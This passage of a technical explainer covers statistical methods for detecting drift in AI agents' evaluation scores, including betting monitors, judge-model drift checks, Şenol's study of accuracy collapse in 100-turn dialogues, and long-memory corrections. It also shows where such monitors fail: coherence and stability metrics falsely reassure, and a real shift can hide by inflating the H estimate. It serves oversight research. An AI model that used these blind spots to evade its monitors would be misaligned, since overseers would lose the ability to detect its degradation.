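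Li uses such bets to tell whether a falling score comes from the system or from the judge model. The judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of items that people have already labeled. Since these items never change, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human labels. A second betting monitor watches this gap. If it raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of steps afterwards, Li concludes that the judge has changed. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini version to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. An evaluator who scores a long trajectory with a hosted judge model has the same problem and could use the same method.

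A monitor that bets for a long time before anything changes may have little money left when the change comes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a rule that adds a new unit of money at every step:

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) · (1 + λ · r(t)), starting from M(0) = 0

Here λ is the size of the bet and r(t) is how far the new value exceeds its normal mean. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

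The monitor can also learn which measure to bet on. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about a stream of restaurant reviews. When the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the monitor automatically selected the relevant question and detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. This could reveal drift in an agent that nobody had thought to measure. The method estimates normal behavior from a reference sample, and 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

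These guarantees don't hold if an agent's scores have memory. Zhou and colleagues assume independent observations. Li's weaker condition still requires the mean to stay the same given all earlier observations. In an AR(1) series with φ = 0.43, a share 0.2 above the mean raises the expected next share by 0.086, so the bet above would gain 17% on average at that step. A monitor that bets more after high scores could therefore accumulate large gains from memory alone.

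One solution is to bet on the difference between each score and its forecast, which requires a good model of the memory. Another is to compare whole sequences of scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues that scores each step of a trajectory by how likely the final output is to be correct. E-valuator divides the probability of the whole sequence of scores among failed runs by its probability among successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. Memory doesn't invalidate this ratio, because both probabilities are for the whole sequence. But estimating them for sequences of hundreds of steps would take many labeled runs.

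### A collapse in accuracy that the detectors missed

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether detectors can warn of a failure within a single long conversation. In each 100-turn dialogue, a simulated user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked one question per turn, for example how many crates were left. A program calculated the exact answers. Şenol also measured beforehand how hard each type of question was for each model, so that harder questions could not be mistaken for the model getting worse.

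Each model completed 30 dialogues, each in two versions. In one, the model saw the full transcript, including its own earlier replies. In the other, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
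| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the transcript and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

An overseer doesn't usually know the right answers, so Şenol looked for warnings in measures that don't require them. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between successive steps of the model's reasoning, and stability is the similarity between several replies to the same message. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. Coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an overseer who tracked these measures would have been wrongly reassured. A model that has the wrong number of crates in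 its transcript can reason from that number without contradicting itself and give the same wrong answer every time.

Şenol tried five detectors:

- CUSUM.
- Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM.
- EWMA, which watches an average that gives recent values more weight.
- DDM, which watches the error rate.
- ADWIN, which compares older and newer values in a window of changing length.

No detector gave a reliable early warning across models. The collapse began at the first turn, before a detector could estimate normal behavior. The collapse also occurred in the dialogues meant to serve as the reference, so in most configurations no accuracy threshold kept false alarms below the 5% target.

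The summary version avoided the collapse, which left only planned changes in question difficulty to detect. CUSUM applied to accuracy caught 6 of 18 such changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 and 16, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change. The setup contributed to these poor results because it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In a later analysis, a CUSUM without this delay caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes for each model when applied to accuracy, but raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanged dialogues. Using coherence instead caught only 5 to 8 changes, usually later.

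In a separate experiment, Şenol tested the effect of a model's own replies by revealing 48 math problems piece by piece and either keeping the model's earlier replies in the context or removing them. When the replies were kept, the success rate fell from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini, from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B, and from 96% to 85% for Llama-4 Scout, though the last drop was not statistically significant. In the long dialogues, this effect is confounded with the effects of the growing transcript and the growing number of events to track.

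All these models were small or old by late 2026, and the tasks were arithmetic and record-keeping. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test Gemma 4 31B, a newer model. The collapse may therefore not occur at the same point in current agents, many of which can also keep records in files. Calibrating a detector on deteriorating runs is a problem whatever the model.

### How large a drop one conversation can reveal

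Even a good signal may be too noisy to reveal a change in a single conversation. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple monitor can detect. The monitor averages correct answers over the last W turns of m dialogues and raises an alarm when the average falls too low. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the drop must be at least

(1.645 · σ₀ + 0.84 · σ₁) / √(mW)

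where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, and each answer counts as 1 or 0. The table uses a starting accuracy of 0.8 and windows of 20 turns. The third column spreads the 5% over the 67 times that the monitor checks the average between turns 34 and 100. The last gives the approximate drop that Şenol's actual detectors needed in simulations.

| Dialogues pooled | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks | Drop needed in simulations |
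|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The planned changes in Şenol's dialogues lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so most were too small to detect in one dialogue.

The formula assumes answers are independent, and Şenol notes that positive dependence makes the smallest detectable drop larger. If the answers had long memory with H = 0.8, 20 turns would carry about as much information as 3 independent ones, and the smallest detectable drop for one dialogue and one check would rise from 0.24 to roughly 0.56. Getting back to 0.24 would take six independent dialogues, which someone watching a single agent doesn't have.

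### Setting the threshold with a memory estimate

The best use of a memory estimate in drift detection is to set the detector's threshold. Because of the slow averaging described in the first section, the mean score over n steps has a standard error of about n^(H−1) standard deviations, the same as the mean of n^(2−2H) independent scores. The table gives both values for 1,000 steps.

| H | Standard error of the mean, in standard deviations | Equivalent number of independent scores |
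|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 251 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 4 |

These figures are for fractional Gaussian noise. The fractional model in the first section gives 18 instead of 16 at H = 0.8, because its correlations at short lags are slightly weaker.

The standard deviation the evaluator uses to standardize the scores is less certain too. According to *How the instability of ranks under long memory affects large-sample inference* (2016), the error in a sample variance can also shrink as slowly as n^(H−1), and the usual theory can understate that error.

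Suppose an overseer watches the trading agent's average score over the last 100 steps and sets the alarm at three standard errors above normal. If the scores are independent, the alarm level is 0.3 standard deviations above normal, and an unchanged agent exceeds it about once in 740 checks. If H is 0.8, the true standard error is 0.4 instead of 0.1, and an unchanged agent exceeds that same level in more than one check in five. The overseer has to raise the level to 1.2 standard deviations to restore the original false-alarm rate, and the detector will then miss most smaller shifts.

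Errors in the estimate of H carry over to the threshold. If the estimate is off by 0.1, which is common with 200 steps, the alarm level for a 100-step average is wrong by a factor of 1.6. Strong short memory can also inflate the estimate, as an earlier section showed, and make the threshold too high.

The evaluator can instead skip the memory estimate, run the detector on many reference runs without drift, and choose a threshold that few of them cross. This method assumes nothing about the form of the memory, but it requires many runs. Şenol calculates that if a detector raises no alarms in 12 reference runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. By the same formula, it takes 59 runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. With fewer runs, the evaluator can set the threshold from simulated runs, as with the confidence intervals described earlier, but the threshold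 is then only as accurate as the model used to simulate them.

The right alarm threshold also depends on what the overseer wants to detect. Long memory can produce long stretches of high values even when the agent hasn't drifted. An alarm during such a stretch is a false alarm for drift, but the client's money has still gone into the wrong stocks. An overseer who wants to catch any costly stretch should set the threshold by the cost, and use the memory estimate only to judge whether the agent is likely to recover by itself.

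### Tests for a shift under long memory

After a run has ended, an evaluator can test the whole series for a shift at an unknown step. The standard CUSUM test finds the point where the running total of deviations from the mean is furthest from zero. Wenger (2020) reports in *memochange-Tutorial* that, in simulated series of 500 values with no shift, the test wrongly detected a shift in 5.6% of series with short memory and 99.2% of series with d = 0.45. The error rate would be lower for weaker memory, because d = 0.45 is near the upper limit for a stationary series. Krämer and Sibbertsen had shown in *Testing for structural change in the presence of long memory* why the usual critical values fail in long-memory series.

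Statisticians have developed several tests that allow for long memory. Some divide the test statistic by an estimate of how much the mean varies under long memory. A review by Wenger, Leschinski and Sibbertsen found that these tests tend to detect real shifts well but often report shifts that aren't there. Others use self-normalization. *Rank-based change-point analysis for long-range dependent time series* (2020) traces the use of this approach on long-memory series to work by Shao in 2011. Self-normalized tests divide the statistic by a measure of how much the running totals vary on either side of the suspected shift. This measure grows with the memory of the series, so false alarms stay near the intended rate.

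*Testing for change-points in long-range dependent time series* (Betken, 2014) applies this idea to ranks, which makes the test robust to a few extreme scores. The evaluator replaces each score with its rank in the whole run. For each split in the middle 70% of the run, they compare the sum of the ranks before the split with the sum expected if the mean were constant, and divide the difference by the self-normalizer. The largest result is the test statistic. The 5% critical value still depends on H, rising from 7.3 at H = 0.6 to 10.3 at H = 0.9.

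In Betken's simulations of series with 100 or more values, the test falsely detected a shift in 4.9% to 5.5% of them. The tradeoff is lower power, or a smaller chance of detecting a real shift. The table gives the power at the 5% significance level.

| H | Shift of 1 standard deviation halfway, 100 steps | Same shift, 500 steps | Shift of 0.5 halfway, 500 steps | Shift of 1 after a quarter of the run, 500 steps |
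|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

At H = 0.9, making the run five times longer hardly improves detection, because the extra steps add little independent information. Early shifts are also harder to detect than ones halfway through, which is a problem if an agent tends to go wrong early.

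Other tests recover some of this power. Wenger and Leschinski (2021), in *Fixed-bandwidth CUSUM tests under long memory*, propose self-normalized CUSUM tests that controlled false alarms in simulations and detected more shifts than competing tests. *Testing for a Change in Mean under Fractional Integration* points out, however, that some existing tests compute their basic statistic as if the series had no memory and correct for memory only afterwards, which is unlikely to give the best power.

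Another approach is to remove the memory by fractional differencing and then apply the standard CUSUM test. This works for a complete run, but differencing weakens a lasting shift. If d = 0.3 and the agent's mean rises by 1, the differenced scores are higher by 1 at first, by about 0.4 after ten steps, and by only 0.2 after a hundred. A detector applied to the differenced scores of a running agent would therefore be most likely to catch the shift soon after it happens.

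### How a shift can hide itself

Nearly all these corrections require an estimate of H, and a shift in the mean raises that estimate. The test may then miss the shift because it looks like the normal fluctuation of a long-memory series. Rooch, Zelo and Fried (2016) call this a vicious circle in *Estimation methods for the LRD parameter under a change in the mean*. They simulated series of 1,000 values with a true H of 0.7 and found that the typical error of the local Whittle estimate was 0.04 without a shift, 0.12 with a shift of one standard deviation halfway through the series, and 0.22 with a shift of two standard deviations.

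A real shift in an agent's scores can raise the estimate of H enough to make the shift look much less significant. In the earlier run of 1,000 independent scores with a one-standard-deviation shift halfway, the averages of the two halves differ by almost 16 standard errors. But the log-periodogram estimate with m = 31 corresponds to an H of about 0.94. An evaluator who used that H to calculate the standard error would find a difference of only about 2.3 standard errors, before correcting for having searched the run for the most likely split.

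Rooch and colleagues tried several solutions. One method finds the most likely position of a shift, which doesn't require knowing H, then subtracts the shift and estimates H from the adjusted series. This reduced the error in H to about 0.04, whether or not there was a shift. With three shifts of one standard deviation, the error rose to 0.11. Subtracting further shifts one after another doesn't solve this, because it also removes the slow swings that belong to a true long-memory series and makes the estimate of H far too low.

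Another method estimates H separately in many short overlapping blocks and averages the results. A shift affects only the few blocks that contain it. With blocks of 31 steps, the error was 0.03 for every size of shift. But when the series also had short memory, the error rose to 0.22, because the method can't distinguish short memory from long in blocks that short. Rooch and colleagues recommend blocks of more than 100 steps to be safe. An agent's scores probably have short memory, so they would need these longer blocks, and a 1,000-step run would provide fewer than ten that don't overlap.

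Reference runs avoid this circularity more directly, because a shift in the tested run can't affect an H estimated from other runs. The evaluator estimates the mean, standard deviation and H from runs under normal conditions, then uses these values to test the new run. Several reference runs are better than one long one. With H = 0.8, a single 1,000-step run leaves an error of 0.25 standard deviations in the mean, while 20 independent runs of that length reduce it to about 0.06.

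The reference runs must be free of drift, unlike Şenol's full-transcript dialogues. If the score normally changes as the context fills, the evaluator should compare each step with the same step in the reference runs, and subtract the average across those runs before estimating H. The reference runs must also involve similar work, because a market crash could change both the mean and the memory of the trading agent's score.
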